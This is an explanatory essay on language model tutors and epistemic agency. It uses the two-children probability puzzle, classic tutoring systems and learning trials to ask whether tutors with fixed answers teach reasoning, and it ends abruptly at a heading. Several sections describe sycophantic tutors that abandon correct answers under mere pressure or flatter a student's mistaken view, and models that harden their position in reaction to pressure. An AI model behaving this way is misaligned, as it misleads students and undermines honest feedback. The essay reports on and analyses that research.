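# Can a language model tutor that never changes its mind teach students to reason?

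## What does it mean for a tutor to change its mind?

A language model tutor is a program that teaches by conversation. Its replies come from a large language model, a neural network trained on vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Before such models existed, researchers spent decades building conversational tutors called intelligent tutoring systems, for which experts wrote the subject knowledge, hints and feedback rules by hand. Now a developer can produce a fluent tutor from a single prompt, and products such as Khan Academy's Khanmigo already reach millions of students, as Adak, Hazra and colleagues (2026) note in *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?*, a survey of the field.

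Whether a language model tutor can teach students to reason may depend on how it responds to objections. Some tutors keep their answer whatever the student says, and others drop it as soon as the student objects. In both cases, the quality of the student's argument has no bearing on whether the tutor changes its answer. That may affect what the student learns and also their epistemic agency, meaning the capacity to form, test and revise beliefs for reasons they can assess themselves.

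### The two-children problem

A probability puzzle illustrates the issue. A family has two children, and at least one is a boy. What is the chance that both are boys, if boys and girls are equally likely and the children's sexes are independent? In birth order, the children in a two-child family can be boy-boy, boy-girl, girl-boy or girl-girl, each with probability 1/4.

Suppose a researcher picks a family at random from all the two-child families that have at least one boy. This rules out girl-girl and leaves boy-boy, boy-girl and girl-boy, which are equally likely. The probability that both children are boys is therefore 1/3.

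Suppose instead that someone meets one of the two children at random, and it is a boy. A mixed family is now less likely, because in a mixed family the person would have met the girl half the time.

| Family | Share of all families | Chance that the child met is a boy | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two boys | 1/4 | 1 | 1/4 |
| One of each | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Two girls | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

Families with two boys contribute 1/4 out of a total of 1/2, so the answer is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/2 × 1/2) = 1/2. Martin Gardner, who published a version of the puzzle in *Scientific American* in 1959, at first gave 1/3. After readers objected, he accepted that the wording does not determine the answer.

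Suppose a tutor has answered 1/3. One student replies, "Are you sure?" Another replies that if we had learned about the boy by running into one of the children, the mixed families should count half as much. Only the second student has given the tutor a reason to revise. The tutor should now answer that the probability depends on how we found out about the boy, rather than just replacing 1/3 with 1/2.

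### Three things a tutor can revise

After the second student's reply, the tutor could revise its estimate of the student, its teaching plan or its position on the problem. Classical tutoring software keeps these separate. *A Comprehensive Review of AI-based Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (Zerkouk, Mihoubi and Chikhaoui, 2025) describes a domain model, which holds expert knowledge of the subject; a student model, which keeps a running estimate of what a particular student knows or believes; a tutor model, which decides when and how to step in; and a user interface. When a student types an answer, the software compares it with the domain model, updates the student model, and lets the tutor model choose the next hint. The student model and the teaching plan change constantly, but the student's answers do not alter the domain model.

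Much of this picture carries over to language model tutors. In the scheme of Adak and colleagues, the tutor infers the learner's state from the conversation, picks a teaching action to match, and treats what the learner does next as new evidence. They coded about 88 studies of such tutors for seven features. Twenty of the studies model the learner's state explicitly, and 14 of those 20 use the estimate to choose a later action. None of the seven features records whether the tutor ever revises its view of the subject, so a tutor could be adaptive in every respect the survey counts without ever conceding a point about probability.

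Revising the student model can look like open-mindedness. A tutor that hears the second student out and then offers an easier explanation of why the answer is 1/3 has changed its opinion of the student and its plan for the next five minutes, but not its position on the answer. *Can a tutor that never changes its mind teach reasoning?* is about changes in that position.

### Four kinds of tutor

A fixed-position tutor keeps its stated view on the subject matter whatever the student argues. Older tutoring software is built this way, and developers can push a language model in the same direction. Gregory Kestin and colleagues at Harvard gave their physics tutor all the correct solutions in advance to stop it from making things up, and KQED reports that other developers have also supplied answer keys. A key in the prompt makes a fixed position more likely but doesn't guarantee it, because the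 model still bases each reply on both the key and the student's objections.

A sycophantic tutor moves toward a student's view to please the student, even though the student has given it no good reason to. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026) includes a case in which a student thinks that a minimum wage never causes unemployment. The tutor concedes that if this is in the student's notes, it is the correct answer for that course. The notes are some evidence of what the lecturer will mark as right, but very little evidence of how a minimum wage affects jobs.

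An evidence-responsive tutor revises its view when the student offers a relevant argument or relevant evidence, and otherwise holds it.

A neutral tutor withholds its view and teaches through questions and hints. This design is popular because a tutor that gives the answer may leave the student nothing to do. But a neutral tutor can still have a view. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving*, Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues (2025) trained a mathematics tutor to guide students toward a solution without giving it away, and in some versions the tutor first plans its reply in text that the student cannot see. If the student makes a good objection, the tutor may or may not change its hidden view, and the student has no direct way to find out.

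How would an observer tell a sycophantic tutor from an evidence-responsive one? Watching a single change of answer will not do it. Both tutors might go from 1/3 to "it depends" after the same conversation. The observer has to vary what the student offers. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, do this with two kinds of follow-up message. A pressure message disagrees and adds no information ("I don't think that's right, are you sure?"). An evidence message supplies a reference note that bears on the question. They then define two rates:

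- *Unsupported yielding*: of the questions that the model first answered correctly, the share on which it gives a wrong answer after pressure.
- *Rational updating*: of the questions that the model first answered wrongly, the share on which it gives the correct answer after evidence.

A fixed-position tutor scores near zero on both yielding and updating. An evidence-responsive tutor scores low on yielding and high on updating. A sycophantic tutor scores high on yielding and quite possibly on updating too, because a tutor that accepts anything will also accept good evidence. All four models that Ma and colleagues tested sometimes yielded and sometimes updated.

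Only abandoning an answer that was correct in the first place counts as unsupported yielding. "Are you sure?" is a fair invitation to check one's work, and a tutor that finds and corrects a slip has its own reason for changing its answer. However, both rates depend on each question having one correct answer, and the two-children problem doesn't have one until someone specifies how we learned about the family. For that problem, the relevant test is whether the tutor addresses the missing condition.

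Responding to evidence sometimes means keeping the same answer. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) told models to choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. Suppose a model chooses candidate B, who has priority, and the user then withdraws that priority. B is still the right choice if B also has the highest score, but the models often dropped B anyway. Similarly, if a tutor has defended the answer 1/3 both by counting families and by citing a textbook, and the student shows that the textbook has a misprint, the tutor should give up the citation but keep the answer, because the count still supports it.

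Stubbornness can also be a response to pressure. *BeliefScope* (Guo and Cui, 2026) tested each model on the same proposition with evidence, with pressure, with both, and with neither. When instructed to resist pressure, some models moved in the opposite direction from the user's push, which the paper calls reactance. A tutor that becomes more certain of 1/3 because a student insisted it was wrong is no more responsive to reasons than one that gives in.

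All of this depends on someone judging what is relevant. Guo and Cui could screen their scenarios beforehand to check that the evidence was informative and the pressure was not. A tutor has to judge in mid-conversation, about an argument that the learner may have put badly. A third student might object that the children are independent, so the other one is a boy with probability 1/2. That number is right for the chance meeting, but the argument fails as an objection to 1/3 for the selected families, because selecting a family for having at least one boy doesn't single out either child as the "other" one. An evidence-responsive tutor would have to spot and explain this mistake, and perhaps also notice that the student is close to a better argument.

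### How a language model holds or drops a position

A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these do not normally change during a conversation. The model produces a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from a probability distribution that depends on all the text so far, including any instructions or answer key from the developer. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues write the probability of the tutor's next utterance as the product of its token probabilities, and they treat the sequence of earlier utterances as the complete state of the tutoring session.

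A tutor revises its position by replying to a longer text, which now ends with the student's objection. Nothing in the model is overwritten, and the text still contains the tutor's original answer and every claim that anyone has since withdrawn. Park and colleagues contrast this with a symbolic reasoning program, which deletes a withdrawn premise and recomputes what follows from the rest. A language model has to act as if the premise were gone while the words remain in its input, and no step guarantees that it reconsiders.

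Models that give in to pressure tend to do so early. *Beyond the Sycophancy Score* (2026) examined conversations in which a simulated user pushed for an answer up to three times. When a model gave in, it began to do so right after the first push in 84% of cases. A model that got past the first push usually held out for the whole conversation. Models can also change position more slowly, without anyone objecting. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that reading long documents on a topic could be enough to shift models' stated views.

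Once the conversation ends, the revision is usually lost. Developers freeze the weights at deployment, so an agent that has worked out a hard request today "starts from zero when it recurs tomorrow", as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) write in *Learning on the Job*. They propose an external memory that condenses each episode into written rules and feeds them back into later conversations. OpenAI describes a similar process in which ChatGPT compiles memories in the background from a user's chat history, but says on its help page, *How does “Reference saved memories” work?*, that the system does not retain every detail. Research on models that keep updating their own weights after release, such as *In-Cell Learning* (2026), is still an exception.

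If a student persuades a teacher on Monday to give up the answer 1/3, the teacher will probably teach the problem differently to the next class. A language model tutor without memory will still tell the next student 1/3, and may tell the same student 1/3 on Tuesday. Any benefit a student gets from winning an argument with such a tutor therefore has to come from the conversation itself.

### Behaviour and belief

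The distinctions above do not depend on whether language models have beliefs, a question on which philosophers disagree. Geng and colleagues define a shift in belief as a change in how a model responds to the same question after more text has been added before it, and they expressly leave internal belief aside. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026), in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, similarly go by what a model does with a claim: whether it presents the claim as true, can give grounds for it, and uses it to work out what else follows.

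The extra conditions are useful because a model's actions can differ from its words. Geng and colleagues also had models choose actions that implied a stance, and the choices did not always shift as much as the statements did. A tutor might agree that the answer depends on how the family was found, then still use 1/3 as the correct answer when marking the student's next attempt. It is reasonable to say a tutor has changed its mind only if it answers the same question differently, can give reasons for the new answer, and relies on that answer for the rest of the conversation.

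Some researchers take talk of a model's beliefs more seriously. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave models 16 differently worded questions and decisions about each of 500 cases in areas such as screening for kidney disease. They inferred a single number, a degree of belief, from a model's answers to some prompts, then used it to predict the model's answers to others. This worked well for the most capable models. They also found that a model's inferred belief can change as it reasons, so it sometimes makes sense to distinguish the model's belief within one conversation from that of the underlying model. For a tutor, the belief within the conversation is the one that matters, because it is the only one the student can change.

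### What learning to reason could mean

Students might learn several skills from such a tutor that are all called reasoning. They might get better at solving new problems, at arguing (giving grounds, answering objections), at revising their own beliefs when evidence comes in, or at judging whether an unfamiliar claim is true. A student may have one of these skills without another, for example by solving probability problems fluently but never reconsidering an opinion. There is no reason to assume that one kind of tutor is best for teaching all of them, and a trial that measures one skill does not show how the tutor affects the others.

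In each case the test is how well the student does on new problems once the tutor is gone. Results with the tutor present can be badly misleading. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues scored their tutor partly by how much more often a student could solve a problem after the dialogue than before it. The students were language models, and they answered with the dialogue still in view. With no penalty for giving answers away, the tutor raised the solve rate by 36 percentage points, but it revealed the solution in about 90% of conversations, and much of the gain could be copying.

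The same gap appears with human learners. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) summarises a trial by Bastani and colleagues with roughly 1,000 high-school students, in which unrestricted access to GPT-4 improved performance in mathematics practice by 48% but lowered scores on a later unassisted exam by 17%. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), Liu, Christian and colleagues gave adults fraction problems with an AI assistant in a sidebar, then removed it without warning. On the last three problems, the group that had used the assistant solved 57%, against 74% for those who had worked alone. That comparison may have kept weaker participants in the AI group, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77% when the researchers repeated the experiment with a pretest to screen participants fairly. By contrast, *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of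 Generative AI* (2026) found that students with access to AI during a study session did better on a later test than those without, and some of the advantage remained a week afterwards. All three trials compared access to AI with no access, and none varied whether users could argue the AI out of an answer.

*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (Trattner, 2026) gives three conditions for a sound test of how well a student judges claims. The student must work without the AI, since otherwise the test measures the two together. The claims must be new, so that the student cannot pass by remembering a correction. The test must also come some time after the student has used the AI, so that recent memory is not mistaken for lasting change. The same conditions suit the other kinds of reasoning.

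A week after the two-children problem, a suitable test might be the same problem with three children. If someone picked the family for having at least one boy, seven of the eight equally likely kinds of family remain, and the chance that all three children are boys is 1/7. If someone met one child at random and it was a boy, the chance is (1/8)/(1/2) = 1/4. A student who understood why mixed families count for less in the second case can work out both answers, but remembering only that the tutor changed its answer from 1/3 to "it depends" is not enough to get either. Few studies of language model tutors have used a test like this. Of the 88 that Adak and colleagues coded, ten measured learning in human students, and one measured transfer to new material or retention after a delay.

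## How much do students learn from tutoring software whose answers are fixed?

Nearly all tutoring software before language models kept the same answers whatever the student said, so researchers have decades of evidence on how much students learn from such tutors. Ranganathan, VanLehn and Van de Sande describe this software as supervising practice, such as a series of mathematics exercises or physics problems. The problems almost always have a well-defined set of correct solutions, or at least clear criteria for judging a solution. The software uses some of this knowledge to give feedback and hints.

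### How a classic tutoring system works

When a student solves 3x + 5 = 20, simple practice software marks only the final value of x, while an intelligent tutoring system checks each line. Experts have already written rules that generate the acceptable steps and often some common mistakes. If the student writes 3x = 15, the software accepts it as the result of subtracting 5 from both sides. If the student writes 3x = 25, the software can match this to a known mistake, adding 5 on the right instead of subtracting it, and show a message that experts wrote for that case. A student who asks for help gets a hint about the next step, then a more specific hint, and eventually the step itself.

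*Multimedia learning with cognitive tutors* (2026) describes Cognitive Tutors, a family of systems from Carnegie Mellon University that adapt to each student. They guide the student through each step of a problem and estimate which small skills the student has mastered, such as subtracting a number from both sides of an equation. They then choose further problems until the student has mastered every skill. VanLehn points out in *What Do Human Tutors Do?* that in most systems a student can ask for help with a step, but cannot ask other questions or steer the software away from the problem.

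The estimate of mastery often comes from Bayesian knowledge tracing, a method that Albert Corbett and John Anderson published in the mid-1990s. It assumes that a student either knows a skill or doesn't, and it uses four probabilities:

- *p*, the current estimate that the student knows the skill
- *s* (slip), the chance that a student who knows the skill gets the step wrong anyway
- *g* (guess), the chance that a student who doesn't know the skill gets the step right
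- *t* (learning rate), the chance that a student who doesn't yet know the skill learns it from this attempt

The software first applies Bayes' rule to the student's answer. After a correct answer, the estimate becomes p(1 − s) / [p(1 − s) + (1 − p)g]. After a wrong one, it becomes ps / [ps + (1 − p)(1 − g)]. The software then allows for learning by adding t times the remaining probability that the student doesn't know the skill.

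Suppose that p = 0.40, s = 0.10, g = 0.20 and t = 0.15.

| Student's answer | Estimate after Bayes' rule | Estimate after the learning step |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75 | 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.15 = 0.79 |
| Wrong | 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.48) = 0.08 | 0.08 + 0.92 × 0.15 = 0.22 |

A second correct answer would raise the estimate from 0.79 to 0.95, a common threshold for moving the student on to something new.

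These formulas allow for slips and lucky guesses, but not for a mistake in the answer key. Suppose the software's answer to the two-children problem is 1/3. A student who enters 1/2 because they picture meeting one of the children at random has correctly answered a reasonable reading of the question. The estimate still falls from 0.40 to 0.08, the same drop as for a student who enters 1/2 because "it's either a boy or a girl".

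A correct answer can also mislead the software, which counts it as evidence of knowledge even if the student copied it. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* examined this risk on ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. After ChatGPT came out, high-school students' average time on word problems, which they can paste into a chatbot, fell by 31%, while time on graphing problems stayed about the same, according to FutureEd's *Math Students May Learn Less Using AI*. Students preparing for college placement tests got more word problems right in unsupervised practice than before ChatGPT's release, then did worse on the same kind of problem under supervision. The researchers couldn't see whether students were using AI, but a general decline in mathematics should have affected the graphing problems as well.

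### Matching a conversation to a script

Some tutoring programs with fixed answers let students explain their thinking in ordinary language. The best known is AutoTutor. Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis began developing it in the late 1990s and have since used it to teach computer literacy, physics, biology and critical thinking.

For each AutoTutor question, experts write a model answer, split it into short statements called expectations, and list common misconceptions. AutoTutor presents the question, which usually takes a few sentences to answer, and compares what the student types with every expectation and misconception. Early versions did this with latent semantic analysis, which represents each text as a vector, a list of numbers based on how often words occur together in a large collection of documents. Two texts count as similar if their vectors point in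 nearly the same direction. The method ignores word order, so it can fail to distinguish a claim from its reverse.

If the student leaves out an expectation, AutoTutor gives a hint, then prompts for a missing word or phrase, and finally states the point itself. If the student's words resemble a misconception, it corrects the student. VanLehn (2011), in *Now that ITS are as effective as human tutors*, analyses the student's explanation as a series of steps, so AutoTutor resembles the equation tutor but works through conversation.

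An AutoTutor lesson on the two-children problem might have two expectations, that three kinds of family remain and that they are equally likely. Its list of misconceptions might include the claim that the answer is 1/2 because the other child's sex is independent. A student might object that mixed families should count half as much if we ran into one of the children. The objection is good, but it is on neither list. Depending on the wording, AutoTutor might wrongly classify it as the misconception, or ignore it and hint at the next expectation. The experts could include the objection in the script only if they thought of it in advance.

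### How large are the gains?

Researchers usually report the benefit of tutoring as an effect size, *d*, which is the difference between the tutored and comparison groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. If *d* is 0.76, the average tutored student would score higher than about 78% of the comparison group.

In a 2011 review, VanLehn compared human tutoring and computer tutoring with instruction that covered the same content without a tutor. Many researchers believed that human tutors had an effect size of about 2.0 and intelligent tutoring systems about 1.0, but VanLehn estimated 0.79 and 0.76. University of Pennsylvania's *Intelligent Tutoring Systems* reports, from the same review, an effect size of 0.31 for software that judges only the final answer. Checking individual steps therefore seems to matter a good deal.

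A later meta-analysis, Kulik and Fletcher's *Effectiveness of Intelligent Tutoring Systems* (2016), combined 50 controlled evaluations and found a similar average, with a median gain of 0.66 standard deviations. The gain depended heavily on whether the tests were locally developed or standardised, which suggests that students improve most on tests that closely match what the software teaches. In an earlier report for the Institute for Defense Analyses, Kulik and Fletcher concluded that tutoring systems can build problem-solving skills and the conceptual understanding that supports retention and transfer.

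Even if software with fixed answers teaches about as well as a person, VanLehn's comparison doesn't show whether it matters that a tutor can change its mind, because human tutors rarely do much that would test this. In VanLehn's account of the research on tutoring sessions, tutors seldom find out what misconceptions a student has, and seldom use Socratic methods such as leading a student to see that their answer has an absurd consequence. They mostly fill in missing knowledge. Students don't challenge their tutors much either. Medical students in one study asked only about 3.3 non-trivial questions an hour, even though the course mattered a great deal to them. The human tutors in these studies probably rarely had a good reason to change their minds.

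Experiments in qualitative physics examined the effect of conversation more closely by covering the same content with all the tutored students. LearnLab's *Interaction plateau* summarises the first two, which compared three forms of natural-language tutoring with a simpler system that told students what the correct step was. All four groups did about equally well, and about one standard deviation better than students who only read a textbook. VanLehn calls this an interaction plateau, meaning that once students get feedback on each step, a richer conversation may not add much. But a tutor leading a student towards a known answer in physics has little to learn from the student, so the result is better evidence about guided explanation than about argument.

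Most of the studies behind these averages tested whether students could solve problems or explain concepts with agreed answers. Few tested how well students could defend a contested claim or judge someone else's objection, the skills that seem most likely to be affected by how the tutor responds to argument.

### Arguing with the software about yourself

A small group of researchers did build software that students could argue with, though the arguments were about what the student knew. An open learner model shows students the software's estimate of what they know, and a negotiable learner model also lets them dispute it. *Evidence-Decision-Feedback* (Cohn, Guo and colleagues, 2026) observes that designers of open learner models concentrate more on making the estimate open to inspection than on controlling the tutoring.

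Susan Bull and Helen Pain built an early example in 1995. Their system, Mr Collins, taught students where to put pronouns in Portuguese sentences. For each rule, it recorded its own confidence in the student's knowledge alongside the student's confidence. If the two differed, the student could ask the system to justify its rating, offer a compromise, or take a short test to show that the rating was wrong. On this one topic the software responded to evidence, since it changed its rating when the student answered the test correctly but not when the student merely insisted.

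Alice Kerly and Susan Bull later used a chatbot for the negotiation in a program called CALMsystem, which they tried with primary-school children. The children became better at judging their own knowledge, and they improved more with the chatbot than when they could only look at the program's model of what they knew. The evaluations were small and focused on self-assessment, so they don't show whether negotiation helps children solve new problems.

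Knowing what one knows is part of epistemic agency, and the children seem to have gotten somewhat better at it by having to persuade the program. But they could negotiate only about their own knowledge, not about the subject. With a learner model like this, a student could persuade the software that they understand conditional probability, but not that 1/3 is an incomplete answer to the two-children problem. If the software used that problem as the test, the student would have to enter 1/3 to be credited with understanding.

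### Giving a language model the answer key

Unlike AutoTutor, a language model can understand objections that no expert scripted, but developers often still supply the solutions. Copa, a GPT-5-based helper for high-school physics, compares students' work with an expert's version to find gaps. When Cohn and colleagues tried it with 33 pairs of students, Copa asked fewer probing questions and made more suggestions as the pairs progressed. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show how much Copa helped them learn.

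The high-school trial of GPT-4 mentioned earlier is much more informative. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues ran it at a Turkish school in autumn 2023 and report it in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). About 50 classes took part in four 90-minute sessions. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam with questions that each resembled a practice problem. The researchers assigned each class to one of three groups for the practice period. The first had only notes and a textbook, the second also had GPT Base, an ordinary chat with GPT-4, and the third had GPT Tutor, which used the same model with a longer prompt. For each problem, that prompt contained a correct solution, common mistakes, teachers' advice on how to respond to them, and an instruction to give hints but not the answer.

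| | Practice score compared with textbook group | Exam score compared with textbook group |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% higher | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% higher | about 1% lower, not statistically significant |

GPT Tutor, the guarded version, prevented the harm, but the students who used it learned no more than those with a textbook. The data are compatible with effects from a loss of about 9% to a gain of about 7%, which is a fairly precise estimate. Yet the students who used GPT Tutor believed they had done significantly better on the exam.

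GPT Tutor had both an answer key and hints, so the trial can't fully separate which of them prevented the harm, but the mistakes GPT Base made without a key offer a clue. When Bastani and colleagues asked GPT Base for the answer to each of the 57 practice problems ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. Its logical errors, which were much more common than its arithmetic ones, hurt students' practice scores but had no clear effect on the matching exam questions. The researchers concluded that GPT Base did harm mainly because students used it as a crutch, and the students' most common message was "What is the answer?" If the researchers are right, GPT Tutor probably protected learning more by withholding the answers than by having the correct ones.

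The result comes from one school and an old model. Alp Sungu, one of the researchers, told Dolan that they had used fairly simple prompts and that long-term learning needs much more study (*Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, 2026). Current models would make far fewer mistakes on high-school mathematics, so developers now have less reason to supply an answer key just for accuracy.

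A larger trial in March 2026 used a more elaborate tutor. *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues, 2026) studied more than 6,000 students in grades 6 to 8 in Hamilton County, Tennessee, who practised mathematics for one class period on a platform called NUMI. All the students had the same videos, problems and worked solutions, and half also had an AI tutor that never revealed the final answer. After a mistake, the tutor named the likely misconception and went through the solution, asking a question at each step. A separate component marked each reply true or false against the stored solution. The researchers also randomly assigned half the students to a mastery condition, in which they had to get three answers in a row right before moving on.

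The tutor slowed students down and helped them recover from mistakes. In the mastery condition, students without AI got the next problem right 32% of the time after a mistake, and access to the tutor raised this by 8.5 percentage points. Students with the tutor also needed about one fewer attempt to reach their next correct answer, though they took almost three minutes longer. These comparisons call for some caution because the tutor also affected which students made mistakes.

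A week later, when students were tested without the tutor, its benefit was much less clear. On the test question that matched the first exercise, students in the mastery condition got 40.2% right if they had used the AI and 37.0% if they hadn't, a difference just short of statistical significance (p = 0.065). On the broader measure, which compared practised with unpractised topics, the tutor had no clear effect. The gain on the matching question came from the harder topics, where students who had used the AI scored 50% and those who hadn't scored 44%. One would expect a tutor to help most on harder topics, but the researchers treat this comparison as supporting evidence rather than a main result.

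Among students without AI, the mastery rule raised the share who got three answers in a row right by 29 percentage points, but it did not improve their scores a week later. A run of correct answers may show only that a student can repeat a procedure they have just seen, which is a problem for software that uses such runs to track knowledge.

### Do students give the tutor anything to respond to?

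NUMI started the conversation after a student made a mistake. When students have to start it themselves, they often don't. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial of Khanmigo in 18 middle schools in the same district. Students who were behind in mathematics practised on Khan Academy with Khanmigo one click away. It gave hints and asked questions but withheld answers. Over a school year, their scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations more than those of students in the usual remedial sessions. The researchers would expect about the same gain from Khan Academy without AI.

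Almost every student tried Khanmigo, but the typical student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Most messages were very short answers or clicks on suggested prompts, and only 14.5% contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

This complicates the case for tutors that revise their answers in response to evidence. Being able to change a tutor's answer can't help a student who never challenges it, and most of these students barely spoke to the tutor. But students may see little point in arguing with a tutor that already has the answer and is only guiding them to it. The Khanmigo trial doesn't show whether these students were reluctant to argue in general or were responding reasonably to this kind of tutor. To find out, researchers would have to tell some students, truthfully, that a good objection can change the tutor's answer,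 and see whether they object more.

### Fifty-two causal studies

Walker, Fesler and colleagues (2026) at Stanford University reviewed the wider evidence. They found 52 papers with strong evidence of cause and effect in a repository of 1,686 papers about AI in schools, and 42 of the 52 studied tools for students. Students tended to learn more when they used AI to understand material than when they used it to produce work, but neither use helped consistently.

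In an experiment by Cao and colleagues with 199 US college students, those who immediately got the correct answer and an explanation from GPT-5 did better on a later test than those who first got encouragement and hints. This looks like the opposite of the Turkish result. Timing may explain the difference, since Cao and colleagues' students got the answer as feedback on their own attempt, whereas many of the Turkish students asked for it instead of making an attempt. Walker and colleagues suggest another explanation, that the Turkish tutor had specific guidance from teachers, while the hints in the newer study came from the AI. Under either explanation, a tutor can state its answer and students can still learn, so developers don't have to choose between a tutor that hides its position and one that does the student's work.

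Some results are more encouraging than those from Turkey and Tennessee. A trial with 1,423 students in Sierra Leone compared standard mathematics lessons with an eight-week program in which teachers used Google's Gemini Guided Learning in half the lessons. The students with Guided Learning finished 0.26 standard deviations ahead, but they also worked in pairs and discussed the material as a class, so the AI may not account for the whole gain. In a British trial with 165 students, human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before sending them. Students did at least as well as those with human tutors alone, and better when they moved on to new topics.

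The review's summaries mention the quality of students' argumentation for only two of the 52 studies. Kao and colleagues found that Taiwanese tenth-graders who used ChatGPT's Study Mode, which asks Socratic questions and gives feedback, scored higher on argumentation and critical thinking than students who had feedback from peers or no extra support. Stadler and colleagues had university students research a scientific question with ChatGPT or Google, and the ChatGPT group gave weaker reasons for their recommendations. The contrast suggests that questions and feedback help students argue better than a ready-made synthesis does. Neither study compared an AI that would give up its position for a good argument with one that wouldn't, and none of the other summaries describes such a comparison.

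### What can an answer key teach?

A fixed answer key works well when the question has one correct answer and the key contains it. The student can practise the steps and find out at once where they went wrong, and they can't talk the tutor into accepting a mistake. The large average gains from classic tutoring systems show how much students can learn this way. Students can learn some reasoning too. When the third student in the two-children problem argues that the "other" child is independent, a tutor that holds its position can explain why the argument fails. Ideally, an evidence-responsive tutor would respond to that student in the same way.

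A fixed answer becomes a problem when the student's objection is good. The second student, who points out that we might have met one of the children by chance, needs to hear that the argument succeeds and changes the answer. A tutor that must defend 1/3 can praise the effort or change the subject, but it can't follow the argument to its conclusion. Over many such conversations, the student would get accurate feedback on bad objections but misleading feedback on good ones, which seems a poor way to learn to tell them apart, although no trial has measured the effect.

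Better keys would solve part of the problem. A teacher could write that the answer is 1/3 if someone picked the family for having at least one boy, and 1/2 if someone met a boy at random. The tutor could then accept the second student's point without departing from its key. This works for every objection the teacher anticipates, and a good teacher can anticipate most objections in school mathematics. It works less well in history or economics, where a student may bring evidence the teacher hasn't seen.

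The trials so far compare a tutor that has a fixed answer key with a textbook, worked solutions or an unrestricted chatbot. The next trial in Tennessee, *AI Tutoring After Mistakes*, will follow students for the whole 2027–28 school year and isolate the value of talking to an AI just after a mistake. To find out what students lose when a tutor must stick to its key, researchers would need to give two groups the same tutor and key, let the tutor depart from the key for only one group, and include some problems on which the key is wrong or incomplete.

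## Do children reason better with a peer than with an adult?

Long before language models existed, developmental psychologists compared children who discussed a problem with another child, whom they could hope to persuade, with children who discussed it with an adult, to whom they usually gave way. Most of this research is about moral reasoning, meaning how children justify their judgments of what is fair or right, so it mostly covers questions that have no answer key.

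### Piaget and Vygotsky on the partner

The Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget made the case for peers in *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), partly from watching children play marbles. Children learn through such games that people make the rules and the players can agree to change them, according to Macmillan's textbook extract *Moral Judgment*.

In *The Effect of Peer and Adult-Child Transactive Discussions on Moral Reasoning*, Kruger (1992) sets out the rest of Piaget's argument. When a child and an adult disagree, the child defers to the adult's authority and accepts their solution, so has no motive to keep reasoning. When two children of similar age and ability disagree, neither can overrule the other, so they have to give reasons and look for a solution that takes both views into account. Piaget thought this process was vital to moral development in middle childhood.

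If children stop reasoning with adults because the outcome is already decided, then a partner's openness to persuasion should matter whatever the partner's status. Reasoning with an adult who could really be persuaded should therefore bring some of the same benefits as reasoning with a peer.

The Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky put more weight than his contemporary Piaget on help from someone more capable, whether an adult or a more advanced child. He used the term "zone of proximal development" for the gap between what a child can do alone and with such help. In his account, children first take part in reasoning they couldn't do alone, then gradually learn to do it independently. On this view the adult's greater knowledge is an advantage, and the adult doesn't have to be open to persuasion. The hints in an intelligent tutoring system fit this account well.

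### Counting transacts

To test Piaget's claim, researchers needed a way to measure reasoning within a conversation. Marvin Berkowitz and John Gibbs proposed looking for transacts, which are turns in which a speaker criticises, extends or clarifies someone's reasoning. In their research, pairs of adults whose moral reasoning advanced after a discussion had used more transacts than pairs whose reasoning stayed the same.

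Ann Kruger and Michael Tomasello adapted the idea for children. They sorted transacts into statements, questions and responses, and noted whether each one was about the partner's idea or the speaker's own. If two students were discussing the two-children problem, the six codes might apply to remarks like these:

| Type of transact | About the partner's idea | About the speaker's own idea |
|---|---|---|
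| Statement | "Your answer assumes someone picked the family for having a boy." | "I only meant families where we ran into one child." |
| Question | "Why are the three kinds of family equally likely?" | "Does my way of counting make sense to you?" |
| Response to a question | "Yes, because it allows for how we found the family." | "Because they were equally common to begin with." |

Statements and questions count as spontaneous, while responses count as passive because the partner asked for them. A turn like "I think it's 1/3" isn't a transact, because it gives an answer without reasoning about anyone's reasoning.

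In *Transactive Discussions With Peers and Adults* (Kruger and Tomasello, 1986), 48 girls aged 7 and 11 discussed moral dilemmas with either another girl of the same age or their mother. With peers, transacts made up a larger share of the girls' turns, and the girls produced more of them spontaneously and more often aimed them at their partner's logic. With their mothers, they mostly gave responses, because the mothers kept asking them to clarify their ideas.

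*Children's reasoning with peers and parents about moral dilemmas* (Mammen, Köymen and Tomasello, 2019) found a similar pattern in younger children. Children in Germany worked with a peer or their mother to divide five gemstones between a character who had kept a promise and one who had broken a promise in order to help someone. Among 4-year-olds, 48% of the reasons children gave to a peer challenged the partner's view, compared with 7% of those they gave to their mother. For 6-year-olds, the figures were 33% and 4%.

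These figures are shares of the reasons given, and the totals differ. Conversations with mothers were much longer, and the 6-year-olds gave an average of nearly seven reasons each with their mothers and fewer than two each with a peer. They also gave more unprompted reasons with mothers, about 3.4 per child against 1.6. Only challenges were more common with peers both as a share and in total. So the children still reasoned in front of an adult, contrary to a strong reading of Piaget, but they rarely argued back.

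### Forty-eight girls and two dilemmas

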